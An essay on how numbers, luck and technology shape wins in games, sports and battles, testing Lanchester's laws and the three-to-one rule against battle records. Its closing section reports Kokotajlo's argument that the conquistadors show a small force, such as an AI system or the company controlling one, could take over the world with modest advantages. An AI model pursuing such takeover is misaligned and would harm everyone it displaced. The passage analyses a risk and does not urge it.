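A casino's bets are close to independent trials. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, the casino wins 51.4% of bets on red or black, and over 10,001 bets of equal size it comes out ahead about 99.7% of the time. A mortgage lender also has thousands of borrowers, but their defaults are not independent, because a fall in house prices affects all of them together.

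A tennis match also adds up many small trials. In *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement* (2024), Federer said that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points. *The efficiency of top agents* (Klaassen and Magnus, 2009) estimates that male players were on average 1.1% less efficient than they could be at winning points on their own serve. Correcting this would raise a player's chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and could raise his expected prize money at Wimbledon by 18.7%.

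Federer's record also shows the effect of shared luck. If he had had a 54% chance of winning every point, whether serving or returning, he would have won about 86% of best-of-three matches and 91% of best-of-five. He won fewer, probably because his chance per point depended on the opponent and on his form that day. If it had been 50% in half his matches and 58% in the other half, he would have won only 74% of best-of-three matches. Winning a point also makes a player slightly more likely to win the next.

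Team sports differ in how reliably the better team wins. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, used betting odds to estimate the better team's chance in a single game between two randomly chosen teams on neutral ground. The median was 67% in professional basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. Over a best-of-seven series, a 67% chance per game becomes an 83% chance of winning the series, while 56% becomes only 63%. Lopez and colleagues calculate that baseball's playoffs would need series of about 75 games to favour the best teams as strongly as basketball's do.

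The number of scoring chances probably explains part of why the better team wins more often in basketball than in hockey. A basketball game has around 200 possessions, while a hockey game is often decided by one or two goals. But American football also has few scores, and the better team wins nearly as often as in basketball. Gaps in ability between teams must matter too, and results alone can't separate their effect from that of the number of chances.

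The number of shots fired in a battle is a poor guide to the number of independent trials. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) says that random effects make simulations of particular battles diverge from the recorded results. In a battle between large armies, the luck of individual shots should nearly cancel out, so the divergences probably come from causes that affect many shots at once or from wrong estimates of strength.

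The Battle of Britain looks like a long series, because the two air forces fought day after day for months. *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, by Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, simulated alternative campaigns by drawing days at random from the real one, so some days could appear several times and others not at all. To represent different German decisions, the study made certain days more or less likely to be drawn. It could not estimate Britain's actual chance of victory, but according to the University of York, an earlier German start and a consistent focus on airfields would have cut a 50% chance to less than 10%, and a 98% chance to 34%. These examples suggest that a few high-level decisions could outweigh an advantage built up over many days of fighting.

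A land battle can depend on even fewer events if it ends when one army gives up. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, a study of the American Civil War, models the chance of winning using only the fraction of its men that each side can lose before it stops fighting. Suppose these breaking points are independent and typically vary by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction. Under the square law, an army with 10% more men then wins only about two thirds of the time, and its chance is nearly the same with 100,000 soldiers as with 1,000.

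## What records of battles show about Lanchester's laws and the three-to-one rule

Lanchester offered no data for his laws. Soldiers had repeated the three-to-one rule, that an attacker needs three times as many men as the defender, for about a century before anyone tested it on a large collection of battles. Neither the laws nor the rule fits the historical record well in its exact form, but the record gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from extra men.

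### Iwo Jima

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from the American invasion of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. For an analysis published in 1954, J. H. Engel had daily figures for American casualties but only two figures for Japanese troop strength, about 21,500 men at the start and almost none at the end. Engel used the square law to calculate how many Americans should still have been in action each day, and judged by eye that the calculated curve matched the recorded numbers.

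In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal (2022) repeated Engel's analysis with the same data and scored each fit by R-squared, which is 1 when the calculated and recorded numbers are perfectly correlated. Engel's curve scores 0.994, and the best version of the linear law scores 0.903. A "logarithmic" law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size, scores 0.941. A wide range of formulas between and around these laws also score above 0.99.

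The square law therefore fits very well, but so do many other formulas. Stymfal suggests that this is because nobody knows how many Japanese were left on any given day, so a researcher can give each formula whatever Japanese curve makes it fit. The American curve is also easy to match, because its largest movements come from the arrival of 6,000 and then 13,000 reinforcements, which the researcher enters into every model. A curve in which the Americans lose 580 men every day, however many Japanese remain, scores about 0.91, slightly better than the linear law.

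The choice of law also changes the estimate of how effective the soldiers were. Each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American under the best square-law fit, but the two were equally effective under the best linear fit. Anyone who used Iwo Jima to predict another battle would have to choose between these estimates, and the data don't show which is right.

### Comparing many battles

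Other researchers have compared total losses across many battles. For two equally effective armies, the linear law predicts equal losses whatever their sizes, while the square law predicts that an army twice the size of its enemy loses half as many men, at least early in the battle. In 1962 D. Willard tested these predictions on battles from 1618 to 1905 by estimating an exponent that should be 0 under the linear law, 1 under the square law, and in between if a battle mixes the two kinds of fighting.

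*The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) reports that estimates of the exponent ranged from −0.27 to −0.87. (Fain assigns 0 to the square law and 1 to the linear law, but the article's formula implies the reverse.) An exponent of −0.5 means that an army with twice its enemy's numbers loses about 1.4 times as many men as the enemy. Fain repeated the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and got −0.59.

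Taken literally, a negative exponent means that soldiers become deadlier as their own side loses men, which Willard thought should trouble military theorists. A more likely explanation is that the larger army was often attacking a strong position. Fain found support for this when she replaced headcounts with scores that also took account of weapons, terrain, defensive position and sometimes morale. The exponent rose to 0.47, about halfway between the two laws. But neither version explains even a tenth of the variation in losses, and the scores depend on analysts' judgement. This kind of test can show whether larger armies lose fewer men overall, but it can't separate the effect of numbers from other differences between battles.

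Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, plotted force ratios against exchange ratios for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. He saw mostly noise. Lanchester had expected modern weapons to make numbers more valuable, but Lawrence found no clear difference between the two periods. The only curve he could imagine drawing through the points was a hyperbola, which the square law predicts because the attacker's relative losses should halve when its relative numbers double. However, two unrelated ratios can produce a similar plot, with most points near the corner and a few far out along each axis.

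The American Civil War gives the square law some support. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) found that the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers effectively engaged, which is what the law predicts for soldiers who are actually fighting. Kirkpatrick presents this finding as a limitation of the law, because an army's total numbers matter less than its ability to get its units into action. The law may therefore describe the firing line reasonably well but fail for whole armies, many of whose soldiers are marching, waiting or out of range.

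### Daily records from Korea, the Ardennes and Kursk

Daily figures for both armies allow a better test because they show whether losses change as the armies' sizes change. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, used daily figures from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The square law did not fit the campaign as a single battle, but it did fit when they divided the campaign into three battles of six or seven days, each with its own rates of effectiveness. A model in which losses stayed constant within each of the three periods fitted just as well. An army's size usually changes little in a week, so the two models make almost the same predictions. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that they had neither proved nor disproved the square law.

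Studies of the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 disagree. Jerome Bracken analysed the first ten days and found that the linear law fitted best. R. D. Fricker used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. Stymfal reports that in Fricker's best formula, an army's losses depended on the cube of its own size and not on the enemy's size. Studies of the Battle of Kursk in 1943 also disagree, with one favouring the logarithmic law and another the linear law. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes examined both battles and found that no basic law fitted well or was consistently better than the others.

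The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* lists nine tests since 1975 and concludes that none established the square law, or really even the linear law, for land combat. (The institute studies historical combat data, continuing the work of the American military historian Trevor Dupuy.) The tests draw on only four sets of records (the Italian engagements, Inchon–Seoul, the Ardennes and Kursk), so they are less independent than the article claims. Some of them favoured the linear law, so the article's conclusion is a little too harsh. The tests are still good evidence against applying the square law to a whole land campaign. Lanchester himself thought the law suited a naval battle better.

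A side with a small edge finishes with far more survivors under the square law than under the linear law. A general who plans on the square law is counting on an advantage that grows as the battle goes on, and nobody has reliably found such an advantage in records of land campaigns.

### Ants and chimpanzees

Studies of animal fights have given mixed results. Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams (2005) set groups of fire ants against each other in different numbers and counted the dead. The losses did not fit the square law, and a group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size, as under the linear law. Michael Wilson, Nicholas Britton and Nigel Franks (2002) found that a model based on the square law predicted which groups of wild chimpanzees would approach a stranger's recorded call. The model implies that chimpanzees should fight another group only if they outnumber it by about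 1.5 to 1.

The ant experiment is the more direct test because it measured deaths, whereas the chimpanzee study measured willingness to fight. It also has an advantage over every record of human battles, in that the experimenters chose the numbers on each side, so a group's size did not depend on its prospects of winning.

### Versions of the three-to-one rule

The three-to-one rule is older than Lanchester's laws, and people have used the name for several different claims. The simplest is that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers to win. Christian (2019), in *An Examination of Force Ratios*, cites two possible origins. One is an 1863 letter by Abraham Lincoln about the forces needed to defend Richmond and Washington. The other is German doctrine at the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, which called for a 3-to-1 ratio against a defender with equal training, equipment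 and morale.

A more precise version of the rule gives the defender an even chance of winning at 3 to 1. The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* traces this version to a 1991 text for students at the US Army's staff college. The text attributes the ratio to "historical experience" and uses it only as a starting point for positioning units, which a commander could later reinforce or withdraw. By 2014, an Army field manual put the defender's chance at over 50%. The Army has also published a table of "historical minimum planning ratios", with 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one and 1 to 1 for a counterattack.

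Other versions of the rule concern losses, and they contradict one another. Suppose 3,000 soldiers attack 1,000 equally armed defenders, who lose 90 men. Under a rule in the Army's 1958 manual for umpires of exercises, the attacker loses a third as many, or 30. Under a rule for armoured forces in a 1967 edition, the two sides' losses are equal at 3 to 1, so the attacker would lose 90. According to a 1992 RAND report, each side loses the same fraction of its force if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain, so the attacker loses 270.

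Lawrence found almost no support for any of these. Only one of the 243 older battles and one of the 628 modern engagements came close to RAND's combination of a 3-to-1 force ratio and a 3-to-1 exchange ratio. The older battles are a weak test because only 12 had force ratios between 2.5 and 3.5. But about 100 modern engagements fell in that range, and if RAND's version were even roughly right, many more of them would have had exchange ratios near 3-to-1.

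The rule has influenced combat models anyway. A post that appears with the Dupuy Institute's *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database* discusses a RAND model that calculates ground losses using a version of the rule and that the US Army War College has used for training. The developers of another model checked its results partly against the three-to-one rule, but agreement with an untested rule is not evidence that a model is accurate.

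### The debate over NATO's defences

In the 1980s the rule became part of an argument about whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. If an attacker needed three times the defender's strength, NATO could hold with much smaller forces than the Warsaw Pact's. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on the rule and argued in 1982 that the Soviets could not win quickly in Central Europe. The military analyst Joshua Epstein rejected the rule and proposed a dynamic model, which follows a battle over time.

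The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes how the argument in the journal *International Security* turned to historical data. Epstein cited Trevor Dupuy's research against the three-to-one rule. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data and conclusions, Dupuy defended them in a 1989 article, and the editors then ended the exchange. Dupuy had a large stake in the matter because his earlier organisation had built a database of 601 battles and engagements for the US Army (Bader, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE) Data Enhancement Study (CDES)*, 1986).

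Attackers have won hundreds of battles with less than a 3-to-1 advantage, so they do not need that ratio to win. But a collection of past battles of every sort could not settle other parts of the dispute, such as how a Soviet attack on prepared positions in Germany would turn out, or how quickly NATO could move troops to the threatened places.

Even if the three-to-one rule held exactly in each local battle, it would not have made NATO safe. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, starts from RAND's equal-fraction version of the rule and assumes the square law, under which each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker. Davis then lets the attacker concentrate on a few sectors and make weak attacks elsewhere to hold the defenders in place. With these tactics, the attacker typically breaks even at a theatre-wide force ratio of about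 1.5 to 1.

Suppose a defender has 100 units in each of four sectors. An attacker with 600 units can put 300 in the first sector and 100 in each of the others. The overall ratio is only 1.5 to 1, but the attacker has a 3 to 1 advantage in the first sector. The defender can respond by moving reserves, so the result depends on which side can move faster. In mobile fighting where the defender has no particular advantage, Davis estimates that an attacker might break even with 0.8 or 0.9 times the defender's strength.

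### How often attackers win

The table gives the attacker's success rate by force ratio. The Second World War figures come from The Dupuy Institute's *The World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019). The 1904–1991 figures, which include the Second World War cases, come from another of the institute's 2019 posts, which tests the Army's rule on the full division-level database. The last column covers the institute's older battles.

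| Attackers per defender | Second World War | 1904–1991 | 1600–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% of 9 | 22% of 9 | 54% of 13 |
| 0.50–0.99 | 30% of 50 | 42% of 77 | 54% of 81 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% of 128 | 55% of 150 | 56% of 71 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 61% of 117 | 59% of 123 | 63% of 38 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 73% of 48 | 71% of 56 | 50% of 16 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 82% of 44 | 83% of 53 | 57% of 7 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 76% of 41 | 69% of 48 | 100% of 5 |
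| 3.50–3.99 | 85% of 26 | 77% of 30 | 0% of 2 |
| 4.00–5.99 | 68% of 59 | 65% of 66 | 75% of 4 |
| 6 or more | 94% of 35 | 95% of 39 | 67% of 6 |

Attackers in the twentieth century won roughly 70% to 80% of engagements at force ratios of around 3 to 1, so the Army's claim of an even chance is wrong for these engagements. In the Second World War, attackers won most engagements even at ratios of 1 to 1.5.

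Battles in the American Civil War fit the three-to-one rule more closely. The two armies had similar weapons, training and officers. Attackers won only about 10 of 40 battles when they had less than twice the defender's numbers, three of six when they had slightly more than twice, and all three when they had at least three times. A defender with a real advantage could therefore hold off a larger army, but even here the break-even point seems to have been nearer 2 to 1 than 3 to 1.

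### How steep the curve is

The Second World War column can serve as a rough win-probability curve. If the force ratios in each group of battles are near the middle of the group's range, the ratio form with a built-in defender's advantage fits best with a decisiveness exponent of about 1.1. Leaving out battles above 3 to 1, where the success rate stops rising steadily, raises the exponent to about 1.5. In both fits, an attacker with equal numbers wins about 45% of the time.

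This means a 10% edge in numbers changes the attacker's chance of winning by only about three percentage points. The larger army wins about 48% of the time if it attacks, and if it defends, the smaller army's attack succeeds about 42% of the time. The choice between attacking and defending therefore matters more than the extra men. Doubling the numbers of an attacker that starts out equal to the defender raises its chance from about 45% to between 65% and 70%.

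Other collections of battles give very different slopes. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) examined 543 battles from 1620 to 1973. Attackers won 51% of the time when they had no numerical advantage and 68% of the time at 3 to 1 or more. An exponent of about 0.4 would produce a difference of this size, and a 10% numerical advantage would then raise the chance of winning by only one percentage point.

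The curve is much steeper for 116 engagements between the Western Allies and the Germans in 1944. All five attacks failed when the attacker was outnumbered or the sides were about equal. Attackers succeeded in 79% of 48 attacks at ratios from 1.15 to 1.88, 90% of 21 attacks at around 2 to 1, and all 42 attacks above 2.7 to 1. The exponent is about 4, but it could easily be 2 or 6 because only five attacks were near or below equality. Hwang's estimate from combat power ratios in the same war is similar, at 3.42.

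The steeper slope makes sense because these armies were of roughly equal quality and fought in similar conditions, so a headcount leaves out less than it does in a more varied collection. On the Eastern Front in 1943, German attacks at ratios of about 1.2 to 1.9 succeeded 94% of the time, while Soviet attacks at about 1.2 to 1.65 succeeded only half the time. The Dupuy Institute infers that German divisions were two or three times as good as Soviet ones. If the less effective army tends to bring more men, a curve for both armies' attacks together will be flatter than the curve for either army alone.

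Even the same two armies can have different results at the same force ratio. According to the Dupuy Institute, American attacks on the Germans in Italy succeeded 42% of the time at ratios of 1.22 to 1.49, and 43% of the time at 1.50 to 1.95. This is little more than half the rate for Allied attacks at similar ratios in 1944. Mountains may explain part of the difference. The slope for 1944 is therefore a poor guide to battles elsewhere, even when the two sides are known to be equally good.

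These figures also depend on what counts as a victory and what counts as a battle. For 1944, the institute counts an attack as a success if the attacker advanced, whatever the losses. In the Italian engagements, analysts judged the winner from casualties, the distance advanced and how much of the objective the commander achieved. When the institute removed 102 limited or minor attacks from its Second World War data, the success rate at ratios of 0.50 to 0.98 rose from 30% to 43%, so the apparent steepness near equality depends partly on whether small probing attacks are included.

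### Attackers choose their battles

A more serious problem with all these curves is that commanders can attack with few men where they expect to win easily, and bring many more where they expect strong resistance. The records therefore combine the effect of numbers with the commander's judgement about everything else.

Battle records can hide the benefit of larger forces when commanders send more men against stronger defenders. Suppose the decisiveness exponent is 2, and an attacker with equal numbers wins 60% of the time against a poorly prepared defender and 20% against a fortified one. With twice as many men, the attacker's chances rise to 86% and 50%, increases of 26 and 30 points. A sensible commander might attack poorly prepared defenders with equal numbers and use a two-to-one advantage only against fortified ones. Attackers would then win 60% of the recorded battles at 1 to 1 but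 only 50% at 2 to 1, even though doubling the force improves their chances against both kinds of defender.

The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* reports that outnumbered attackers won 13 of 17 engagements in the Arab–Israeli wars between 1956 and 1973. Attackers with three to six times the defender's numbers won only about 3 of 11. Israel made 16 of the 17 outnumbered attacks. Its forces were much more effective, so its commanders could attack with fewer men, and there is no reason to think they would have done worse with more.

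In 1945 American troops on Okinawa attacked Japanese positions with large advantages in numbers, which they needed because the positions were so strongly fortified. Yigit's data include three failed attacks on Kochi Ridge at ratios between 2.9 and 3.9, and a failed attack at Kakazu at about 7 to 1. Battles like these may explain why the success rate for the Second World War falls to 68% at ratios between 4 and 6.

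Selection may also explain the flat curve for 1600 to 1900. In the institute's data, attackers who were outnumbered by at least two to one won 7 of 13 battles, although the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that even the most talented general in modern Europe would find it very difficult to beat an army twice as large. In Yigit's data for the Thirty Years' War, attackers without a numerical advantage won 12 of 13 battles. Such attackers probably had better troops, a better position or the benefit of surprise, and many generals who lacked these advantages would have stayed on the defensive.

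Yigit argues that battles like the Israeli victories are biased cases and that the force ratio predicts outcomes well without them. But removing battles because the smaller side won would make any curve of the chance of winning against the force ratio look steeper. Comparing attacks on similar positions by similar troops is better, and the 1944 data partly allow this.

Defenders can also avoid battles they expect to lose, and a weak country may give in before a war begins. Battle records therefore often omit the most predictable victories of large armies, so they again understate the advantage of having more troops.

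Selection can also exaggerate the value of numbers. The Allies in 1944 usually had more aircraft and artillery shells as well as more men, and some of their success at high force ratios must have come from this firepower. A flat curve therefore does not prove that the true effect is steeper. However, most of the examples suggest that commanders' choices hide some of the advantage of numbers.

The tables describe attacks that commanders thought worth making, so they are a reasonable guide for a general who is equally free to choose when and where to fight. A general whose government orders an attack at equal numbers, whatever the state of the enemy's defences, should expect to win less often than the attackers in the tables did with equal numbers.

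## Lopsided battles and extreme exchange ratios

Both sides lost many men in most of the battles in these collections, but in a few famous ones a small force destroyed a much larger one and lost almost nobody. People who expect a technological lead to bring near-certain victory often cite these lopsided battles, so it matters how much of each result came from technology.

The usual measure of a lopsided battle is the exchange ratio, one side's losses divided by the other's. The Dupuy Institute counts everyone killed, wounded, missing or captured in the battle, and leaves out disease and accidents. Other writers count only deaths, or only tanks or aircraft, which can make the ratio several times larger or smaller. When a British and Egyptian army beat the Mahdist state of Sudan at Omdurman in 1898, the ratio was about 230 to 1 counting only deaths, and about 60 to 1 counting the wounded too.

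A small edge does not produce such figures. In the 10% case, a fight to the end under the square law gives a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. Very high ratios are also unstable, because the smaller loss count is close to zero. If one side loses 100 tanks and the other loses two instead of one, the ratio halves.

### Five battles and a raid

| Engagement | Winner's force and losses | Loser's force and losses |
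|---|---|---|
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 Spaniards, none killed | Several thousand Inca attendants, 2,000 or more killed |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | At least 15,000 Zulus, 1,000 or more killed | About 1,800 British and African troops, about 1,300 killed |
| Rorke's Drift, 1879 | About 150 British, 17 killed | 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus, at least 350 killed |
| Omdurman, 1898 | About 26,000 British and Egyptians, 48 killed | About 50,000 Mahdists, about 11,000 killed |
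| 73 Easting, 1991 | 68 US armoured vehicles, one lost to enemy fire | 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles, all destroyed |
| Caracas, 2026 | Nearly 200 Americans, none killed | At least 55 Cuban and Venezuelan guards and soldiers killed |

At Cajamarca in Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men had steel swords, armour, horses and a few guns, while the Incas had clubs, slings and bronze weapons. But Pizarro had invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting and ambushed him in a walled square. Most of the dead were attendants with few or no weapons, and the main Inca army, camped nearby, never fought. The figures for the battle come almost entirely from Spaniards who were there and had reason to exaggerate the odds.

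The two battles of 22 January 1879 make a better comparison, because the British had the same rifle in both. *Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026) recounts how some 15,000 Zulus, armed mostly with spears, defeated a British force with modern rifles and artillery at Isandlwana. Later that day, another part of the Zulu army attacked the mission station at Rorke's Drift, and a small garrison held it through the night. The Zulus lost there despite outnumbering the British by more than 20 to 1, compared with about 8 to 1 at Isandlwana.

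The British commander had left the camp at Isandlwana unfortified and marched away with about half his force. The remaining troops formed a long, thin line in the open, and the Zulus got around it. The garrison at Rorke's Drift fought behind barricades of maize bags and biscuit boxes, with ammunition close at hand. Rifles gave the British a huge advantage over spears in both battles, but how they used the rifles decided which battle they won. British records of their own dead are good, but the figures for Zulu dead are partly guesses.

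Omdurman is closer to a pure case of superior weapons. Kitchener's army had machine guns, artillery, modern rifles and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdists had some older rifles but relied heavily on spears and swords, and they attacked across open ground in daylight. The British counted the dead on the field and estimated the wounded. The ratio also depended on tactics. The 21st Lancers, a cavalry regiment, charged with lances into a much larger force hidden in a dry watercourse and lost 21 men in a few minutes, nearly half of all the deaths in Kitchener's army.

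The raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, in which US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, resembles Cajamarca more than Omdurman. Salem News' *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (2026) reports that some Americans were injured. Cuba and Venezuela published the names of 55 dead, according to Dawn's *23 Venezuelan, 32 Cuban troops were killed during US raid*, while Business Report (2026) cites a Venezuelan official's total of at least 80, including civilians. The Americans had far better technology, but they also chose the time, bombed the capital as they went in, and faced one man's guards rather than a whole army. Maduro's government stayed in place after the raid, and the next day the Venezuelan military recognised his vice-president as acting president.

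### Biddle on technology and mistakes

The battle of 73 Easting is the best documented of these cases. Researchers surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed each vehicle's movements. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops advancing through a sandstorm ran into an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade waiting in prepared positions. The Iraqis fought back and later counterattacked, but they destroyed only one American vehicle.

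The whole war was similarly one-sided. The US-led Coalition lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Biddle (1996) notes in *Victory Misunderstood* that every published forecast of its losses was too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, argued that technology kept American losses so low in the 1991 Gulf War only in combination with a skilled attacker and a defender who made serious mistakes. The Republican Guard had piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in, which showed the Americans where to aim and didn't stop their shells. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many of their tanks were empty when the shooting started.

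Biddle tested this argument with a computer simulation of the battle in which researchers could correct these two errors or take away American advantages. The thermal sights in the table let American gunners see through the sandstorm.

| American technology | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Full | No warning | 5 |
| Full | Poor positions | About 2 |
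| Full | None | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |

With full technology, either error alone was enough to ruin the Iraqis. When the Iraqis made neither error, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles and destroyed only about 30 Iraqi ones. American skill also mattered. In another run with full technology and both Iraqi errors, the American formation was strung out, as a poorly trained unit's might be, and lost more than 25 vehicles.

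Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but have much less effect between two skilled ones. If so, the effect of a technological lead depends on the opponent, and no fixed multiplier can describe it. In the simulation, removing the Americans' thermal sights raised their losses from 2 to 16 when the Iraqis made both errors, but from 2 to 39 when the Iraqis' only error was poor positions.

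None of the simulation runs Biddle reports tested older American equipment against an error-free defence, so they don't show how much the technology helped against a skilled enemy. The error-free defence also assumed Iraqi crews as good as American ones in every respect, which would have required far more than digging in deeper and sending a radio message. When the US Army ran its own version of the simulation with only partly improved positions, American losses stayed much lower.

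### The effectiveness ratio at 73 Easting

The square law can turn the losses at 73 Easting into an estimate of how much more effective each American vehicle was. The Americans started with 68 vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire, while the Iraqis lost all 113. If α is the effectiveness of an American vehicle and β that of an Iraqi one, then

α(68² − 67²) = β × 113²

and α/β is 12,769/135, or about 95.

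This ratio depends heavily on one destroyed vehicle. If the Iraqis had destroyed a second, the estimate would be 48. A single loss is consistent with an average of anywhere from almost zero to five or six losses over many repetitions of the battle, so the evidence shows only that the ratio was probably above 18.

An effectiveness ratio of 95 is not believable as a measure of the weapons, because it would mean that 68 American vehicles could fight about 660 Iraqi ones on equal terms. The square law assumes that everyone on both sides starts shooting at once, but in one sector about 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire. If a tank doesn't fire because it has no crew inside, the formula counts that as poor weapon quality.

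Biddle's simulated losses confirm this. When the Iraqis make both errors, the square law gives an effectiveness ratio between 28 and 45, depending on whether 86 or 113 Iraqi vehicles took part. When they make neither, the ratio falls to between 1.0 and 1.4, although neither side's equipment has changed. At 1.4, the 68 American vehicles would match about 80 Iraqi ones. A planner who used the figure of 95 for a war against a well-trained army would send far too few tanks.

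### Replies to Biddle

In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replied to four critics of the article. One of them, Daryl Press, argued that either better technology or better skill alone would have been enough for a lopsided victory. He cited Burqan, where US Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired on American M1 tanks at close range and failed to penetrate their armour.

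Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which normally leads to far fewer losses than attacking. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between 4 and 11 hits, and the hits on the sides and rear destroyed four M1s. A more skilled defender would have set up more side and rear shots.

Biddle also said that Press was answering an easier question, because nobody had been surprised that the Coalition won, only that it lost so few people. This is a fair defence of his article, but it limits what the article can show about the chance of winning. Press may well be right that either advantage would have been enough for victory, even if it took both to keep losses so low.

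Thomas Keaney gave more of the credit to air power, and War on the Rocks calls the bombing of the Iraqi army the air campaign's most decisive contribution. Biddle notes that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and estimates that at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. They destroyed about 40 Coalition vehicles, or roughly 3 for every 100 Iraqi vehicles that fought. In 1967 Arab armies destroyed about 13 Israeli tanks for every 100 of their own. Skill and ground technology therefore have to explain a factor of about four, which is large but far smaller than 113 to 1.

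Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts instead attributed the result to the Coalition's better situational awareness, and complained that Biddle had generalised from a simulation of one short battle. Biddle answered that the simulation takes up only about eight of the article's 40 pages. Some of the other evidence also supports Biddle's explanation. The Marines attacked with 1960s tanks, mostly without thermal sights, and lost fewer of them than the Army did. At the US Army's desert training centre, American units with the newest tanks regularly lost to a highly skilled opposing force that used Soviet-style equipment. But that force trains constantly on its home ground, so its record probably overstates what an ordinary skilled army could do.

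### Favourable ratios in lost wars

A side can kill several enemies for each of its own dead and still lose the war. Suppose one side will give up after 20,000 deaths and the other after 200,000. The first side needs an exchange ratio better than 10 to 1 to outlast the second. In general, the ratio a side needs is the number of deaths its enemy will bear divided by the number it will bear itself.

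In the First Indochina War, the Viet Minh lost about three people for every one the French side lost, but France withdrew in 1954. A Vietnamese leader is supposed to have told the French that they could kill ten of his men for every one he killed and he would still win. Even at Dien Bien Phu, the defeat that ended the war, fewer soldiers probably died on the French side than on the Viet Minh side, but the Viet Minh took more than 10,000 prisoners.

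In Vietnam, the Americans had a better exchange ratio but no better result. In a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Tollast and Watling report that 1,419 US Marines had died by the time the Marines left their positions near the border with North Vietnam in 1969, compared with about 7,500 North Vietnamese. During the 77-day siege of Khe Sanh, American aircraft dropped nearly 100,000 tons of bombs on an enemy that had no aircraft there. The Americans held the base but later withdrew, and a North Vietnamese division that had fought in the siege was back in action in 1970.

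Few armies fight until they are destroyed, so losses are a poor guide to who wins most wars. *Conventional and Interstate Warfare* (Chenoweth, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median participant in an interstate war since 1816 lost only 4.5% of its forces. In ground battles since 1939, the median loss was 14%, and loss rates did not strongly predict who won the war.

Tollast and Watling distinguish an advantage from overmatch, a gap so large that one side's weapon should win every direct engagement. They judge that well-flown Russian Su-35 fighters could threaten a force of slightly better American F-16s, but that even a less competent F-22 pilot would probably beat a better pilot in an Su-35. If they are right, the probability of winning changes fairly little with small gaps in technology and rises sharply beyond some threshold, which they do not specify.

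Weaker forces have had some success by attacking what the stronger side's advantage depends on. Russia had to keep ships at sea to blockade Ukraine, which exposed them to cheap naval drones. In the 1980s Chad lured Libyan units away from their bases and defeated them piecemeal, although Libya had bombers, helicopters and heavy artillery. By then Chad also had anti-tank missiles and American satellite intelligence, which narrowed the technology gap.

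The same methods can produce an extreme ratio without a large technological gap. In the Falklands War of 1982, British Harriers shot down 23 Argentine aircraft in air combat and lost none. The British had better missiles, but some of the Argentine fighters were faster and could fly higher. The British fleet stayed well to the east, so the Argentines arrived at the limit of their range and often had to turn for home instead of fighting.

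Such advantages can also fade once the enemy has seen them. NATO's air campaigns in the Balkans in the 1990s used technology similar to that used in the 1991 Gulf War but achieved much less, partly because the Serbs had learned what to hide from. Tollast and Watling warn that their cases are a small sample. The cases are also mostly successes, so they show that a weaker force can win, but not how often.

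### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Some writers on AI have used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that a small group could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, discusses Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. All three won within a few decades of one another, with small forces that knew little about the places they attacked. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest advantage in technology, cunning and experience can be enough to take over a region 10,000 times the size of the attacking force. If so, an AI system, or a company that controlled one, might need much less than a superpower's resources to take over the world.

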